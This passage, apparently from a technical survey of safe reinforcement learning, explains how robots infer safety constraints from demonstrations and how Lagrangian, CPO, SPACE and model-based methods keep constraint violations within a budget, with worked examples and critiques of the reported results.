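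A 5 × 5 grid has 2^25, or about 34 million, possible sets of unsafe cells. After four demonstrations, 256 sets were consistent with the demonstrated paths alone, and only three remained once the trajectories that scored better on the task objective were included. No further task could have distinguished between those three, because no better-scoring path crossed just one of the two uncertain cells. Chou and colleagues also prove that, in general, the method can be certain only about an outer layer of the unsafe region, as deep as the system can travel in one time step. A trajectory that goes deeper also has to cross that layer, so either part could be what makes it unsafe.

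### The maximum-likelihood version

Anwar and colleagues replace the grid with a neural network, which makes the idea usable for robots with many joints. They assume a known reward and a simulator that lacks the real hazards. They also need a model of how the demonstrator chooses. If C is the set of prohibited state-action pairs, a run τ that avoids C has probability

P(τ | C) = exp(β r(τ)) / Z(C),

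and any other run has probability zero. Here r(τ) is the return, β measures how reliably the demonstrator picks runs with high returns, and Z(C) is the sum of exp(β r) over all permitted runs. Prohibiting something that the demonstrator never did makes Z(C) smaller and the demonstrations more probable. With β = 0.5, a demonstrator in the three-route room takes the detour 2% of the time if everything is permitted, 12% if only the short route is prohibited, and always if both shorter routes are.

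The algorithm looks for the most probable constraint as follows:

1. Start with a classifier ζ(s, a) whose output lies between 0 and 1 and should be close to 1 for permitted actions.
2. Train a policy in the simulator to maximise reward, using 1 − ζ as the safety cost and a very small safety budget.
3. Run this policy. Adjust the classifier to raise log ζ on the demonstrations and lower it on the policy's own runs.
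4. Go back to step 2 with the new classifier, and stop when the policy's runs match the demonstrations closely enough for the two adjustments to cancel.

Anwar and colleagues illustrate this with a cartoon of two bridges. In the real world, a lion sits on the lower bridge, so the expert takes the longer route over the upper one. The simulator has no lion, so the first trained policy crosses the lower bridge. Because no demonstration crosses there, step 3 lowers ζ on that bridge, and later policies learn to take the upper one.

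Maximising likelihood alone would tend to prohibit every rewarding thing the demonstrator did not do. The researchers therefore penalise values of ζ below 1, which pushes the classifier towards few prohibitions. The penalty would probably not stop the classifier from prohibiting the middle route, because doing so raises the probability of the demonstrated detour from 12% to 100%.

In one experiment, an agent was supposed to drive laps around a track and collect a reward of 3 at certain tiles. When it knew only the reward, it stepped back and forth on one tile. With the inferred constraint, it performed as well as the expert, who drove around the track. Two simulated walking robots also learned to stay out of a region that the expert avoided, but a variant of GAIL did equally well on that task.

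The difference appeared when the researchers transferred the constraints learned on a four-legged robot to a simple point robot and to a four-legged robot with two disabled legs. Only the constraint from the maximum-likelihood method allowed expert-level performance. The constraints from the GAIL variant and a plain classifier apparently prohibited far too much. Agents using them had no violations, so the problem showed only in their reward, which was lower than that of an agent that ignored the rules.

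The formula holds only when actions have deterministic results, and the method handles only hard constraints. Step 2 is a bigger problem for a real robot, because early policies have to break the rule before the classifier learns it. Zhang and colleagues avoid such exploration by fitting a dynamics model to safe demonstrations, using it to generate nearby runs with higher rewards, and training the constraint to reject those runs. They also use the fact that at a constrained optimum, any change that would increase the reward must violate a constraint. In simulation, they report better constraints and safer policies than earlier offline methods. However, the generated runs are only as realistic as the model, which is trained only on the demonstrations.

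### Mixing safe behaviours

The methods above need to know the demonstrators' rewards, but drivers may have different destinations and preferences that nobody recorded. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) removes this requirement and assumes instead that every demonstrator stayed within the same expected-cost budgets. Its method, CoCoRL, summarises a policy by its feature totals f(π), the expected discounted sums of quantities such as speed or time spent too close to another car. It assumes that each safety cost is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights.

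Now suppose two demonstrated policies are safe, and the agent tosses a coin before each run to decide which to follow, using the first with probability λ. Its expected safety cost is

J_c(mixture) = λ J_c(π₁) + (1 − λ) J_c(π₂) ≤ λd + (1 − λ)d = d.

The argument doesn't use rewards, so it holds even if both demonstrators were slow or clumsy. It also extends to any number of demonstrators. All weighted averages of their feature totals form a shape called the convex hull, and CoCoRL's safe policy set consists of every policy whose totals lie inside it. An ordinary constrained learning algorithm then searches that set for the best policy for a new task.

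The method is conservative because the weights are unknown. Suppose one driver averages 40 km/h with a 20-metre gap to the car ahead, and another averages 60 km/h with 40 metres. An average of 50 km/h with 30 metres is inside the hull. An average of 50 km/h with 60 metres seems safer but lies outside, and the method can't treat it as safe because the recordings are consistent with a rule against leaving such large gaps. Lindner and colleagues prove that this caution is unavoidable because, for any policy outside the hull, some set of rewards and constraints would make all the demonstrators optimal and that policy unsafe.

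The features must also capture what makes behaviour unsafe. A driver who alternates between 20 and 80 km/h averages 50, so a hull built on average speed would include dangerous driving unless time above the speed limit was a separate feature. Estimating the feature totals from recordings adds another error. Lindner and colleagues' formula implies that, with ten features, three constraints, 200 demonstrators and γ = 0.95, about 3,800 runs from each demonstrator would be enough to keep the excess cost below 0.5 with 95% confidence.

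Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward that makes the demonstrations optimal and then maximises it. Lindner and colleagues prove that this can be unsafe. In the mixed-route example, a reward that makes the 23% mixture optimal must score the short and middle routes equally. An agent that always takes the short route is then also optimal under that reward, but it collides in 15% of runs. *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* uses demonstrations differently when the reward is hard to specify. Its agent optimises over the rewards consistent with its existing knowledge, and it avoided potentially harmful states in the experiments.

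In 10 × 10 grids with limits on how often the agent could enter certain cells, CoCoRL consistently produced safe policies, and their return approached the best safe return as the number of demonstrations grew. None of the methods based on inverse reinforcement learning was safe. An idealised imitator that chose the best demonstrated policy for each task matched CoCoRL until the researchers changed the dynamics, and then became unsafe.

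The researchers also tested CoCoRL at a simulated road junction, where it learned constraints from left and right turns and applied them to driving straight ahead. It remained safe and earned high returns with about 200 demonstrations, although these came from optimised controllers, not people. When the optimiser found no policy in the hull, the car defaulted to waiting before the junction. This is safe but earns no reward, so some of CoCoRL's safety record is due to waiting.

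Kim and colleagues object that CoCoRL only replays earlier behaviour and may do very badly on a new task. The objection is fair when the features record every state and action separately. With coarser features, the hull can contain new behaviour, as in the example of driving straight ahead, but the safety argument then depends more on the choice of features.

### What imperfect demonstrators do to the inference

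A method that assumes optimal behaviour will infer false prohibitions from an over-cautious demonstrator. The person who always took the detour may never have tried the middle route, but the method will prohibit that route even though it is within the budget. The control interface can also lead to false prohibitions. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) considers competent experts whose interface forces them into inefficient movements. If a joystick moves only one joint at a time, the operator's avoidance of diagonal movements is not evidence that those movements are dangerous.

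Chou and colleagues allow for inefficient demonstrations by treating a trajectory as unsafe only if its cost is lower than the demonstration's by a large enough margin. If a demonstrator's path may be up to 50% longer than the best safe one, a 12-step detour is evidence only against routes of fewer than 12/1.5 = 8 steps. This marks the short route as unsafe and leaves the middle one open. But the designer has to know the margin, and a large margin reveals little about the constraint. For human recordings from a driving simulator, the researchers treated paths with at least 10% lower cost as certainly unsafe and gave paths with smaller reductions a lower probability of being unsafe. The recovered constraint had the highest error of all their experiments.

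A careless demonstrator causes missing prohibitions, which are worse. If one recording goes through a dangerous region, Chou and colleagues' method marks every cell that recording crosses as safe. CoCoRL is equally vulnerable because a single demonstrator who always takes the short route puts that route inside the hull, and the agent may then take it every time.

Kim and colleagues offer a guarantee that holds even when the demonstrations are somewhat imperfect. With enough training, and provided the true constraint is among the candidates, their method can find a policy that earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator and is almost as safe. They tested it on a simulated four-legged robot by adding random noise to the expert's actions. The method did not recover the exact constraint, but its policy earned more reward than the noisy expert and was just as safe. The guarantee is only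 relative to the demonstrator, so if the demonstrator collides in 10% of runs, the learner may too.

### Learning from several tasks

Demonstrations of several tasks in the same environment can expose false prohibitions. If the demonstrator takes the middle route when fetching a chair, that route cannot be off limits, even if other recordings suggest it is. Kim and colleagues train one policy per task, each with its own known reward, under a single shared constraint. They choose the constraint that the learners violate most relative to the experts, considering only constraints that every expert satisfies. Each new task therefore rules out some prohibitions that a single task would have allowed.

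They tested this in a simulated maze where the robot could walk through walls but incurred a safety cost for doing so. When trained on one task, the method inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Averaging ten separately learned constraints did not work either. Training one constraint on all ten tasks approximately recovered the real walls, and the policies matched the experts in reward and violations.

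Ten tasks were enough for one maze, but identifying a constraint for every state-action pair takes far more. Kim and colleagues' sufficient condition requires as many distinct optimal expert policies as there are state-action pairs, or 100 for a 5 × 5 grid with four actions, and the constraint must restrict each of those experts. They also show that a large enough sample of tasks gives a weaker guarantee of safety on average over new tasks of the same kind, so a kitchen robot could still be unsafe on one unusual task.

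### SafeQIL

SafeQIL, the method in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, works without an explicit constraint. Maximum-likelihood methods score a run by multiplying the ratings ζ of its steps, so a run of 100 steps rated 0.99 each scores only 0.37, and one unfamiliar step can make the whole run score as unsafe. SafeQIL judges each state separately, so the agent can learn to return to safety after a mistake.

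A classifier estimates the probability I(s) that a state comes from the demonstrations. The agent then learns from a blended reward:

R = I(s) · r_task + (1 − I(s)) · log I(s).

For a task reward of 1, R is 0.89 in a familiar state with I = 0.9 and −1.97 in an unfamiliar one with I = 0.1. SafeQIL also discourages the agent from estimating a higher value for an action in an unfamiliar state than for a similar demonstrated state, so that it does not overvalue an untested shortcut.

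The researchers recorded 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks, trained every method three times and ran 40 test episodes each time. VICRL, one of the comparison methods, infers a probability distribution over possible constraints. The table gives average safety costs, with rewards in brackets.

| Task | SafeQIL | VICRL | No constraint | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 34.2 (5.3) | 63.0 (21.9) | 49.2 (27.5) | 0 (11.4) |
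| Circle within a boundary | 29.3 (27.1) | 5.5 (26.3) | 392.2 (58.8) | 0 (24.3) |
| Press buttons | 70.1 (−3.8) | 34.7 (−14.1) | 299.3 (19.5) | 0 (14.1) |
| Push an object | 57.2 (−0.6) | 55.8 (−9.1) | 245.4 (1.5) | 0 (7.5) |

SafeQIL cut the safety cost by 30% to 92% compared with unconstrained learning, and it usually lost less reward than VICRL in becoming safer. But VICRL had a lower average cost on three of the four tasks, and the human demonstrators had no violations. SafeQIL got more reward than the human only on the circling task, and its rewards for pressing buttons and pushing were negative. Removing the cap on values lowered the average cost on the goal task from 34.2 to 29.0 but made it much more variable, so three training runs are too few to tell how much the cap helps. The agent also learns by acting in the environment, so it breaks the unknown rule during training. On this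 evidence, SafeQIL is not ready for a real robot without a separate safeguard.

### When to infer and when to write

A team should write the constraint down whenever it can measure the harm. A force limit or a minimum distance takes one line to write, and an inspector can check it. Writing the rule down matters most when the harm is severe, even if the rule is crude. Inference from demonstrations can find prohibitions only on behaviour that would have earned more reward. If no demonstrated task gave anyone a reason to go near the stairs, the recordings contain no evidence about stairs, and the next task may send the robot there.

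Inferring the constraint is more useful for tacit rules, such as how much room considerate drivers leave for a cyclist. It needs careful demonstrators and, ideally, several tasks with known rewards. If the rewards are unknown but the relevant features are clear, the convex-hull method is better, provided the team is confident that every demonstration was safe.

Even then, an inferred constraint is best treated as provisional. An engineer who sees that it prohibits both shorter routes across the room can ask the demonstrator whether the middle one was dangerous or just unfamiliar. Asking takes little effort, and if the middle route turns out to be within the budget, taking it saves four steps on every run.

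## Improving the policy under a constraint without a model

Once the agent has a starting policy and a safety cost, it can improve by acting. It runs its current policy, measures the reward and the safety cost, and adjusts the policy. The methods in this section are model-free, so the agent usually has to cause some harm to learn how to avoid it.

### Putting a price on safety cost

The most common approach is the Lagrangian or primal-dual method, which replaces the constraint with a price. The agent maximises

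J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d),

where the Lagrange multiplier λ is the price per unit of safety cost. Nobody knows the right price in advance, so the algorithm adjusts it during training:

1. Improve the policy for the current price.
2. Run the policy and estimate its safety cost J_c.
3. Set λ to λ + η(J_c − d), or to zero if that is negative, and go back to step 1.

The step size η determines how fast the Lagrange multiplier reacts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the Lagrangian method requires only small changes to the code of a standard algorithm. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) reports that Lagrangian methods dominate model-free safe reinforcement learning, and their ease of implementation helps explain why.

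In the room with three routes, the detour scores −12 for every λ, the middle route scores −8 − 0.02λ, and the short route scores −5 − 0.15λ. The middle and short routes tie when 0.13λ = 3, or λ ≈ 23.1. The detour is the best choice only when λ is above 200.

Suppose the penalty per collision starts at 0, η is 50, and the agent always finds the best route for the current penalty. The short route is 0.10 over the budget, so each update adds 5 to the penalty. The agent takes the short route at penalties of 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20, and switches to the middle route when the penalty reaches 25. The middle route is 0.03 under the budget, so the penalty then falls by 1.5 per update. After two updates it reaches 22, and the agent returns to the short route. From then on the pattern repeats every 13 updates, with three on the short route and ten on the middle one. Over each cycle the agent averages exactly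 0.05 collisions per run, which meets the budget.

This average obscures two problems. Stopping training at a random moment gives a 23% chance of saving a policy that always takes the short route and collides at three times the permitted rate. The agent also never makes up for the excess collisions in its first five updates. At 100 runs per update, it has 75 collisions in that period, while the budget allows 25. Because the collision penalty is 50 times the accumulated excess in the collision rate, it can stay near 25 only if the agent stays about 50 collisions over budget.

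Starting the Lagrange multiplier at 25 would avoid the early violations, but that requires knowing the right value in advance. A larger η would shorten the period of violations. However, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel observe in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) that convergence proofs have relied on changing the multiplier more slowly than the policy, which leaves time for many violations.

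The alternation comes from the multiplier's objective. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that for a fixed policy this objective, λ(d − J_c), is linear in λ, so the best λ is always at one extreme or the other. The paper adds a quadratic term that makes λ respond continuously. In the room, the agent's choice of route is also all-or-nothing. A tiny change in λ near 23.1 moves every run from one route to the other.

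### Damping the price

Stooke and colleagues compare the usual Lagrange multiplier update to integral control, in which a controller responds to the sum of past errors. Such a controller reacts late because the sum is still small when the safety cost first exceeds its limit and still large when the cost comes back down. On a simulated four-legged robot, the safety cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart.

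Their remedy is the PID controller, a standard tool in engineering, which adds a proportional and a derivative term to the integral one:

λ = K_P(J_c − d) + K_I·I + K_D·max(0, J_c − J_c,previous), or zero if this is negative.

I is the running sum of the excess cost, and the three constants K set the strength of each term. The proportional term reacts immediately to the current excess. The derivative term raises the multiplier whenever the cost is rising, even while the cost is below the budget. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary method.

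In the three-route example with K_I = 50, adding a proportional term with K_P = 100 shortens the agent's first run on the short route from five updates to three. But the agent returns to the short route after one update on the middle route, because the proportional term turns negative as soon as the cost is under the budget. Damping works better when the policy changes gradually, as a neural network policy usually does.

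Stooke and colleagues tested this in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move towards goals among hazards. The ordinary method oscillated or overshot the budget in most environments. Raising K_I removed the oscillations, but the Lagrange multiplier jumped between extremes and the return fell. Adding the proportional term removed most of the oscillations while keeping the return high. In a separate test, the derivative term prevented the overshoot.

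Later evidence is less favourable. *CSPO* (2026) points out that the extra terms add more settings to tune. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports that the violation rate on a simulated pushing task was 51% with K_D = 1 and almost 100% with K_D = 0.001. On a button-pressing task, it was almost 100% at every setting tried. Damping can therefore reduce violations, but a team may cause many of them while searching for the right constants.

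### Trust regions and KL divergence

Another way to limit violations is to change the policy only slightly at each update. The usual measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In a given state, the divergence of a new policy π′ from the current policy π is

KL(π′ ‖ π) = Σ π′(a|s) · log( π′(a|s) / π(a|s) ), summed over the actions a.

It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. It is infinite if the new policy takes an action that the current one never takes. A trust region is the set of policies whose average divergence from the current one is at most a small number δ.

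Suppose the robot takes the short route in 2% of runs and the middle route in the rest. Always taking the short route would give a divergence of 3.9. With δ = 0.01, one update can raise the short route's share to at most about 4.3%, so the robot cannot jump from a safe policy to a dangerous one in a single step.

Small steps are also necessary because the agent has data only from its current policy. To judge a new policy, it uses the advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better action a is than the current policy's average in state s. The exact change in return is

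J(π′) − J(π) = E[ A(s, a) ] / (1 − γ),

where the actions come from the new policy and the states are those the new policy visits. The agent doesn't have those states yet, so it substitutes the ones that the current policy visited. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the resulting estimate has the correct value and slope at the current policy. Further away it can be badly wrong.

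### Constrained Policy Optimization and PCPO

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, applied the same estimate to the safety cost. At each update, their method, CPO, looks for the policy that solves

maximise E[ A_r(s, a) ]
subject to J_c(π) + E[ A_c(s, a) ] / (1 − γ) ≤ d and average KL(π′ ‖ π) ≤ δ,

where A_r and A_c are the advantages for reward and safety cost. No price has to build up first, because the budget applies directly to every update.

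Achiam and colleagues describe this as near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration. If the agent solves the problem exactly, the new policy's safety cost is at most

d + √(2δ) · γ · ε_c / (1 − γ)²,

where ε_c is the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state. With δ = 0.0001, γ = 0.99 and ε_c = 0.1, the extra term is 14. If the budget is 5, the guarantee therefore allows a cost of 19, even with these very small steps.

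Implementations solve the problem only approximately. *TRC* (2023) explains that CPO replaces the reward and the cost constraint with linear approximations and the divergence with a quadratic one. Suppose a robot's collision probability is θ²/20, where θ is its speed, and the budget is 0.05. At θ = 0.8 the probability is 0.032, and the tangent line at that point reaches 0.05 at θ = 1.025. The true probability there is 0.0525, so an update to that speed breaks the constraint even though it satisfies the linear approximation.

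A backtracking line search is the usual safeguard, as *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) describes. The algorithm checks the proposed step and shortens it until the estimated constraint holds. But the estimate comes from limited data. With 100 runs and a true collision probability of 5%, its standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, so the check can't distinguish 5.25% from 5%.

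Projection-based Constrained Policy Optimization (PCPO) first improves the reward within the trust region, then projects the result onto the nearest policy that satisfies the estimated constraint. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* reports that this needs no line search and recovers efficiently when the policy is already over the budget. The paper also bounds the violation at each update and describes the worst case as tolerable if the steps are relatively small. Because the constraint is estimated, a policy that satisfies it may still exceed the real budget.

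*Saute RL* (2022) compared several of these methods on a simulated task called Car Goal and recorded the safety cost of runs during learning. All the methods in the table did about equally well at the task itself.

| Method | Average safety cost | Cost exceeded in 10% of runs | Cost exceeded in 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 16.8 | 53 | 73 |
| Lagrangian with a trust region | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
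| PID Lagrangian | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Sauté | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

CPO and the two Lagrangian methods were only slightly safer than an agent with no constraint. Of the three, the PID Lagrangian method had the lowest average cost but the highest cost in its worst 1% of runs. Across all its tasks, the paper found no significant difference between the PID and ordinary Lagrangian methods, even after considerable tuning. Its own method, Sauté, adds safety information to the state and did far better. However, Sauté's average cost was 0.2 with at least 99% of runs at zero, so the remaining runs had an average cost of over 20.

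The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, so it may not show the others at their best. The benchmark *GUARD* (2023) found that Lagrangian methods were generally the safest of the types it tested. CPO and related methods kept rewards high but compromised safety, particularly on robots with many joints. On this evidence, CPO's guarantee does not make it safer in practice than the simpler Lagrangian method.

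### Adding imitation to the objective

None of these algorithms uses demonstrations, except perhaps to choose the first policy. A team can keep the demonstrations in play by adding an imitation term:

maximise J_r(π) − w·J_D(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where J_D is the total divergence from the demonstrator's policy and w is the imitation weight. The weight can stay fixed, or it can fade so that the demonstrations guide the early training and then lose influence.

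If the demonstrator is unsafe, a fixed weight can keep the agent on the unsafe route for longer. Suppose the demonstrator always took the short route, and the agent receives a bonus of 2 for every run in which it does the same. Under the Lagrangian method, the Lagrange multiplier at which the short and middle routes tie rises from 23.1 to 5/0.13, or about 38.5. The agent then takes the short route for eight updates before it first switches, instead of five. If the demonstrator is cautious and the agent gets a bonus of more than 4 for taking the detour, the detour always beats the middle route, so the agent never learns to take the middle route, which is also safe and is faster.

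Gradually reducing the weight on the demonstrations removes the permanent bias, but the demonstrator still has the most influence at the start, when the penalty for violating the constraint is lowest. If the bonus of 2 shrinks by 10% per update, the agent still takes the short route for seven updates. If the bonus halves with each update, the agent takes the short route for five updates, the same as without demonstrations, but useful advice would disappear just as quickly. The schedule is fixed in advance, so it doesn't depend on whether the demonstrator turns out to be safe.

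*Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) instead adjusts such weights during training. The method tunes how much weight the agent gives to reward and to randomness in its actions while it imitates demonstrators who followed unknown constraints. This avoids a fixed schedule but relies on the demonstrators having respected the constraints.

### SPACE: reward, baseline, constraint

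Safe Policy Adaptation with Constrained Exploration (SPACE) is designed for demonstrators who may be unsafe. Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies*, take a starting policy, which they call the baseline, and use it only as a reference. The learner has its own network and does not begin as a copy. Each update has three steps:

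1. Improve the reward as much as possible within the trust region around the current policy.
2. Project the result onto a region around the baseline, so that the total divergence from the baseline is at most h.
3. Project that result onto the set of policies whose estimated safety cost is within the budget d.

The constraint comes last, so it takes priority over both the reward and the demonstrations.

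Suppose a policy has two parameters and the reward step reaches the point (1, 1). The region around the baseline limits the second parameter to at most 0.4, so step 2 moves the policy to (1, 0.4). The cost constraint limits the first parameter to at most 0.3, so step 3 moves the policy to (0.3, 0.4). Because the two limits are perpendicular, step 3 doesn't undo step 2.

To save computation, the formula that Yang and colleagues actually use calculates both corrections from the point reached by the reward step and subtracts them together. In the example this makes no difference, since (1, 1) − (0, 0.6) − (0.7, 0) is also (0.3, 0.4).

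The shortcut of adding the two corrections does matter when the baseline is unsafe. Suppose the baseline region instead requires the first parameter to exceed the second by at least 0.2. From (1, 1), the baseline correction is (+0.1, −0.1), and the safety correction is still (−0.7, 0). Adding both gives (0.4, 0.9), which breaks the limit of 0.3 on the first parameter. Projecting one step at a time gives (0.3, 0.9), which respects it. The shortcut can therefore violate even the estimated constraint when the correction towards the demonstrator raises the safety cost. SPACE was designed for demonstrators of this kind.

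### When to move away from the baseline

The allowed distance h starts small, so that the baseline guides the early updates. SPACE enlarges h after an update if either

- the safety cost went up, because the region around the baseline may not contain any safe policy, or
- the reward went down, because staying close to the baseline may be preventing improvement.

The new distance is

h + v(J_c − d)²,

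and Yang and colleagues set v to 10. If the budget is 5 and the cost has risen to 7, h grows by 40. If the cost has risen to only 5.1, h grows by 0.1. Unlike a fading weight, this responds to how training is going.

Under this rule, h does not grow if the reward falls while the cost is exactly on budget, even though the agent may need more freedom. h also never shrinks, so one bad early update can let the agent move away from a baseline that would have been useful later. Yang and colleagues prove that a large enough increase in h makes the region around the baseline overlap with the safe policies, but they do not guarantee that the region will contain the best safe policy.

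### How SPACE performed

Yang and colleagues tested SPACE on five simulated tasks, two of which they describe as being about fairness.

| Task | Reward | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Gather | Collect green apples | Collect few red apples |
| Circle | Run quickly around a wide circle | Stay inside a narrower safe area |
| Traffic grid | Keep traffic moving | No light stays red for over 7 seconds |
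| Traffic bottleneck | Let many vehicles through | No human driver is slow for over 10 seconds |
| Car racing | Cover as much track as possible | Brake at most five times |

They used three kinds of baseline: a cautious policy with almost no safety cost, a policy that exceeded the budget, and one whose cost was close to the budget. For car racing, they also recorded 20 minutes of play by a person who knew to stay in the lane but did not know about the braking limit. A policy trained on this recording earned a reward of only about 5.

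SPACE had 10 times fewer constraint violations and 40% more reward on average than the other algorithms. Only SPACE ended up satisfying the constraint on every task. In car racing, it learned to do much better than the human baseline, and it reached a reward of 40 with a third as many violations as PCPO. The policy moved towards the human's behaviour at first and away from it later, as one would hope with an imperfect demonstrator. Enlarging the distance during training earned 2.3 times as much reward as keeping it fixed in the circle task, but made no difference in one version of the gather task.

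The comparison with imitation weights is less convincing. Fixed weights did badly, as expected, but Yang and colleagues report that fading weights matched or slightly outperformed SPACE on the gather and circle tasks. SPACE's advantage over fading weights came mainly from the traffic and racing tasks. It is also unclear how the weights faded. The published rule raises the weight to a power between 0 and 1 after each update, but the paper gives the weight as 1, which would stay at 1 under this rule. The fixed and fading versions gave different results, so the code presumably did not follow the published rule.

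Yang and colleagues also tried two ways of measuring distance for the projections and reported whichever worked better on each task, so their results for SPACE are somewhat better than a team that had to choose in advance would get. The racing constraint counts uses of the brake, so the experiment shows that SPACE can correct a human habit under a new rule but provides little evidence about crashes.

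Copying the baseline and then training on reward worked worse. On most of the gather and circle tasks, these agents satisfied the constraint but hardly improved. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the copied policy being so predictable that it rarely tried new actions and therefore rarely discovered better ones.

The most important limit for a real robot is that SPACE still breaks the constraint while it learns, as its developers acknowledge.

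### What the convergence theorem covers

Yang and colleagues prove that a version of SPACE converges in a number of updates proportional to 1/ε², where ε measures how far the result may be from a stationary point. Halving ε therefore takes up to four times as many updates.

A stationary point is a policy that no small permitted change would noticeably improve, but it may not be the best policy. For example, if a robot has learned to pass an obstacle on the left, small adjustments to its path may not help, even if passing on the right would be much faster.

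The theorem assumes that the safe policies and the region around the baseline each form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. This is usually false for the parameters of a neural network. Averaging the parameters of two safe networks can produce an unsafe one. The proof also applies the projections in sequence, whereas the practical formula adds the corrections together. Convergence concerns only where training ends, so the theorem does not limit the harm done during training.

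### Related methods since SPACE

An agent can also treat its own runs as demonstrations. In *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2023) label a run good if it earns enough reward within the budget, and bad if it exceeds the budget or earns too little. The policy learns to imitate the good runs and avoid the bad ones, then the agent repeats the process with new runs. This works from any starting policy. Hoang and colleagues prove that even if the starting policy is unsafe, a policy satisfies the constraint if it gives every over-budget run zero probability and keeps the relative probabilities of the other runs the same.

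They point out that such a policy may not exist, because the agent controls its actions but not their results. Suppose the robot takes the short and middle routes equally often and then imitates only its collision-free runs. Most short-route runs are collision-free, so the short route's share falls only from 50% to 46%, and the collision rate from 8.5% to 8.0%. It takes nine rounds of this to get below the 5% budget. Also learning to avoid the runs that end in collisions should speed this up.

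Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, come closer to SPACE's design. They alternate one step of imitation with several safety steps, each of which pulls the network's actions towards the nearest safe ones. In a simulated racing task, the share of episodes with a violation fell from 15% under plain imitation to 1%. Imitation with a penalty for violations, at the best weight they found, left about six times as many such episodes as their method. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the constraint eventually holds in the states used for training, but the proof does not cover new states the car might reach. Their policy matched the lap time of plain imitation, so the method improved safety but not speed.

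## Learning a model of the environment and knowing where it is unreliable

A dynamics model lets the agent make many of its mistakes in simulation. The agent tries an action in the model, gets a predicted result and adjusts its policy without moving the real robot.

As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, describe the usual procedure as three steps that the agent repeats:

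1. Collect transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the next state. The first ones can come from demonstrations, and later ones come from the agent's own runs.
2. Fit the dynamics model to all the transitions so far, often together with models of the reward and the safety cost.
3. Improve the policy in imagined runs, in which the policy picks the actions and the model predicts what follows. Then go back to step 1 with the new policy.

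The LAMBDA agent trained on 12 million imagined steps for every real episode of 1,000 steps. Using fewer real steps reduces the need for supervision and the chances of hurting somebody. But the policy is only as good as the predictions it learned from, and an imagined run can include a collision only if the model can predict collisions.

### How prediction errors grow

To imagine a run, the agent feeds each predicted state back into the model to predict the next one, so errors accumulate. Suppose the model adds an error of 1 cm at every step, and the error already present grows by 10% per step. After n steps the total is

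1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1^(n−1) = (1.1^n − 1)/0.1 cm.

The accumulated error is about 6 cm after 5 steps, 16 cm after 10 and 57 cm after 20. By then, the robot's predicted position could be on the wrong side of a half-metre obstacle. The growth rate depends on the system. If errors shrink by 10% per step instead, the total never exceeds 10 cm.

The usual remedy is to simulate many short runs instead of a few long ones. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) summarises a widely used method of this kind, model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), which picks a recorded state, simulates a few steps from there, and trains the policy on a mixture of real and simulated steps. Because the recorded states come from all stages of the task, the short runs can together cover the whole task. The drawback is that a value function has to estimate all the reward that follows the last simulated step, and that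 estimate may also be wrong.

### Ensembles and Gaussian processes

An agent also needs to know where its model is unreliable. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more data reduces it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, such as gusts of wind, and remains however much data the agent collects.

One way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train an ensemble of networks on the same transitions, starting each from different random weights. The networks learn roughly the same thing where there is plenty of data, but their predictions can differ elsewhere because there is little data to constrain them.

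Suppose five networks predict how far a robot will move in one step. On the demonstrated path they predict 10.0, 10.1, 9.9, 10.0 and 10.0 cm, a standard deviation of 0.06 cm. Away from the path they predict 8, 12, 10, 15 and 5 cm, a standard deviation of 3.4 cm. Both sets average 10 cm, so an agent that used only the average would miss the difference. Each network can also predict how noisy the outcome is, which provides an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty.

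However, networks with the same design, trained on the same data, can make the same mistake. If no recording contains a shelf, all five may confidently predict open floor where one stands.

A Gaussian process gives a mean prediction μ(s, a) and a standard deviation σ(s, a) for every state and action. The engineer chooses a kernel, which is a formula for how similar the outcomes at two points should be, given the distance between them. The kernel has a length scale, roughly the distance over which outcomes change noticeably. σ is small near the data and large everywhere else. With a common kernel, one exact measurement reduces σ to 10% of its original value at a tenth of a length scale away, but only to 80% at one length scale and 99% at two.

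Gaussian processes work well for systems with few dimensions, but the time needed for exact computation grows with the cube of the number of data points. Researchers generally use neural networks for camera images and robots with many joints.

### The set of plausible models

Many safety guarantees rely on a set of dynamics that the data have not ruled out. Wendl and colleagues define the set of plausible models after episode n as every function f̃ that satisfies

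|f̃(s, a) − μ_n(s, a)| ≤ β_n · σ_n(s, a) for all s and a,

where β_n sets the width of the band. If the model predicts a position of 40 cm with σ = 2 cm and β = 2, the plausible range is 36 to 44 cm. If a later fit gives 39 to 45 cm, the agent can keep only the overlap, 39 to 44 cm, so the set never grows.

Wendl and colleagues call the model well calibrated if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true dynamics lie inside all of these bands for all states and actions at once. An agent can then bound a policy's safety cost by its highest cost under any plausible model.

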